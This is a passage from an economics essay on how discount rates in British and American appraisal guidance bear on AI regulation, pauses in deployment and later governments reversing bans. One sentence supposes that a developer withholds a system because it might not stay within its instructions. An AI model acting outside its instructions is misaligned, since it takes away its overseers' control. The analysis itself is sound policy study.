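| UK, the same without pure time preference | 3% for 30 years, then 2.57% | 24.8 |
| Freeman and Groom, standard projects | 3% for 30 years, then 2.5% | 25.1 |
| Freeman and Groom, social insurance | 1.5% for 30 years, then 1% | 52.4 |
| US, 2003 version of Circular A-4 | 3% and 7% | 22.8 and 3.4 |
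| US, 2023 version | 2% | 37.2 |

The British government has adopted the 3% headline rate, as the University of York reported. If deployment brings a benefit of 50 units now, only the social insurance rate would rule it out.

The kind of harm can matter as much as the choice between these rates. If the harm were a health injury worth 100 units at today's prices, and the money value of health rose by 2% a year, the injury would be worth 269 units in 50 years. Even at Freeman and Groom's standard rate, that would count for 67.7 units today, so an ordinary British appraisal would also reject the AI system.

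The guidance has also changed how it deals with catastrophe. HM Treasury's February 2026 guidance included an allowance for catastrophic risk that lowered the value of every later benefit, including that of preventing a catastrophe. Freeman and Groom keep the 1% figure but reinterpret it as an adjustment for the fact that ordinary projects tend to yield more in good times. They also recommend leaving individual death risk out of the social rate, in line with the distinction between m and M.

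The earlier guidance required a second calculation without pure time preference for projects lasting more than 50 years. Freeman and Groom would drop this calculation and have officials list undiscounted costs and benefits by date, so that ministers can discuss fairness separately. For effects more than 125 years away, they recommend analysing people's welfare directly, because small changes in the discount rate alter the results too much. They give the same advice for projects that could transform the economy. For irreversible harms such as extinction, they prefer option value to discounting.

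So a British official assessing a rule against catastrophic AI would have good reason not to rely on the standard rates at all. She would still need to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, how much the rule would reduce it, and how badly off the survivors would be. Freeman and Groom's summary includes no worked example for AI, and it is unclear how officials would treat such a rule in practice.

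American regulators use the Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) Circular A-4. The 2023 version replaced the discount rates of 3% and 7% with a single rate of 2%, which fell gradually for effects after 2079. In 2025 the government brought back the 2003 version. OMB's *Discount Rates for Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of Federal Programs* (2026) updates a separate set of rates, which don't apply to regulations.

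### Do calls for delay depend on patience?

In 2023 some experts called for a pause or a slower rollout of AI. Acemoglu and Lensman note that this was partly to give people more time to find the dangers and write suitable regulations. Whether this argument requires a low discount rate depends on how long the delay is and how much good it does.

Suppose the AI system in the earlier example, which has a 10% chance of causing extinction at launch and otherwise doubles everyone's welfare, could be launched now or in six months. Users who discount at 3% should wait if the pause would lower the risk to less than 9.4%, and a planner who discounts at 0.1% should wait if it would lower the risk to less than 9.98%. Both should support the pause if they expect it to remove a tenth of the risk, and oppose it if they expect it to achieve nothing. The discount rate changes the answer only for people who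 expect the risk to fall very slightly, to between 9.4% and 9.98%. The rate matters more for a ten-year pause, which would postpone the benefits for much longer.

The same reasoning applies to a developer that withholds a finished system. If the developer worries that the system won't stay within its instructions, or that criminals will misuse it, the harm could come within months. A harm six months away keeps 98.5% of its weight at a 3% annual discount rate and 99.95% at 0.1%, so we can infer little from the decision about how much the developer cares about the distant future. The developer could equally be protecting its reputation or avoiding lawsuits.

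A developer can also sincerely call for everyone to slow down while continuing at full speed itself. Like the two countries in Tan's race, it may expect its rivals to go ahead anyway, and would gain from an agreement to stop even if nobody became more patient. Employees who warn that AI could kill everyone soon may disagree with their managers about the risk, or about whose deaths to count, while discounting the future at the same rate.

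A low discount rate matters more to the case for delay when the aim is to prevent a harm decades away, such as a gradual loss of human skill, or to protect people not yet born. Asking when supporters of a delay expect the harm to come therefore helps show whether their case rests on a low discount rate.

### When a later government disagrees

A patient planner has to expect less patient successors, and the American case shows how quickly they can arrive. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, OMB issued the 2023 version in November of that year and applied it to proposed rules from March 2024. It covered most final rules only from January 2025, and OMB withdrew it that February. EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* quotes the presidential order behind the reversal and mentions an objection under the Regulatory Right-to-Know Act.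 Under the 2023 version, a loss of 100 units of consumption in 50 years counted for 37.2. After the withdrawal, it counted for 22.8 or 3.4, as it had before.

A ban on a harmful AI system may achieve almost nothing if a later government reverses it. In the running example, the planner calculates that deployment makes the world 45.1 units worse off. If she bans the system and her successor allows it four years later, the benefit and the harm both arrive four years late, and she counts the loss as 44.9 units. The ban would have been worth 45.1 units if it had lasted, but it is worth only 0.2 because the planner hardly discounts the future and so gains little from postponing a loss.

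The benefits of a delay are much more likely to survive a change of government if people use the time to make AI safer. In the example where research halves the risk of extinction during a ten-year wait, the planner gains 91 units compared with launching at once. Suppose a new government launches the system after five years, when research has reduced the risk from 10% to 7.5%. The planner still gains 46 units, because ending the pause doesn't undo what researchers have learned. A planner who expects to lose power should therefore favour safety research, and tests that developers will want to keep using, over a ban that only delays the launch.

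She could also try to bind her successors through a treaty or an independent regulator. But this would protect her policy even if it was wrong, and later governments will know more about AI than she does. Freeman and Groom recommend reviewing the British rate at least every five years, mainly to update the growth forecast, which lets governments respond to new evidence without reopening the whole framework each time. However, a later government can't correct both kinds of mistake equally easily. It can lift the ban if she was too cautious, though it can't recover the benefits people missed. If she was too permissive and nobody can withdraw the system, even a more patient government can't reverse her decision.
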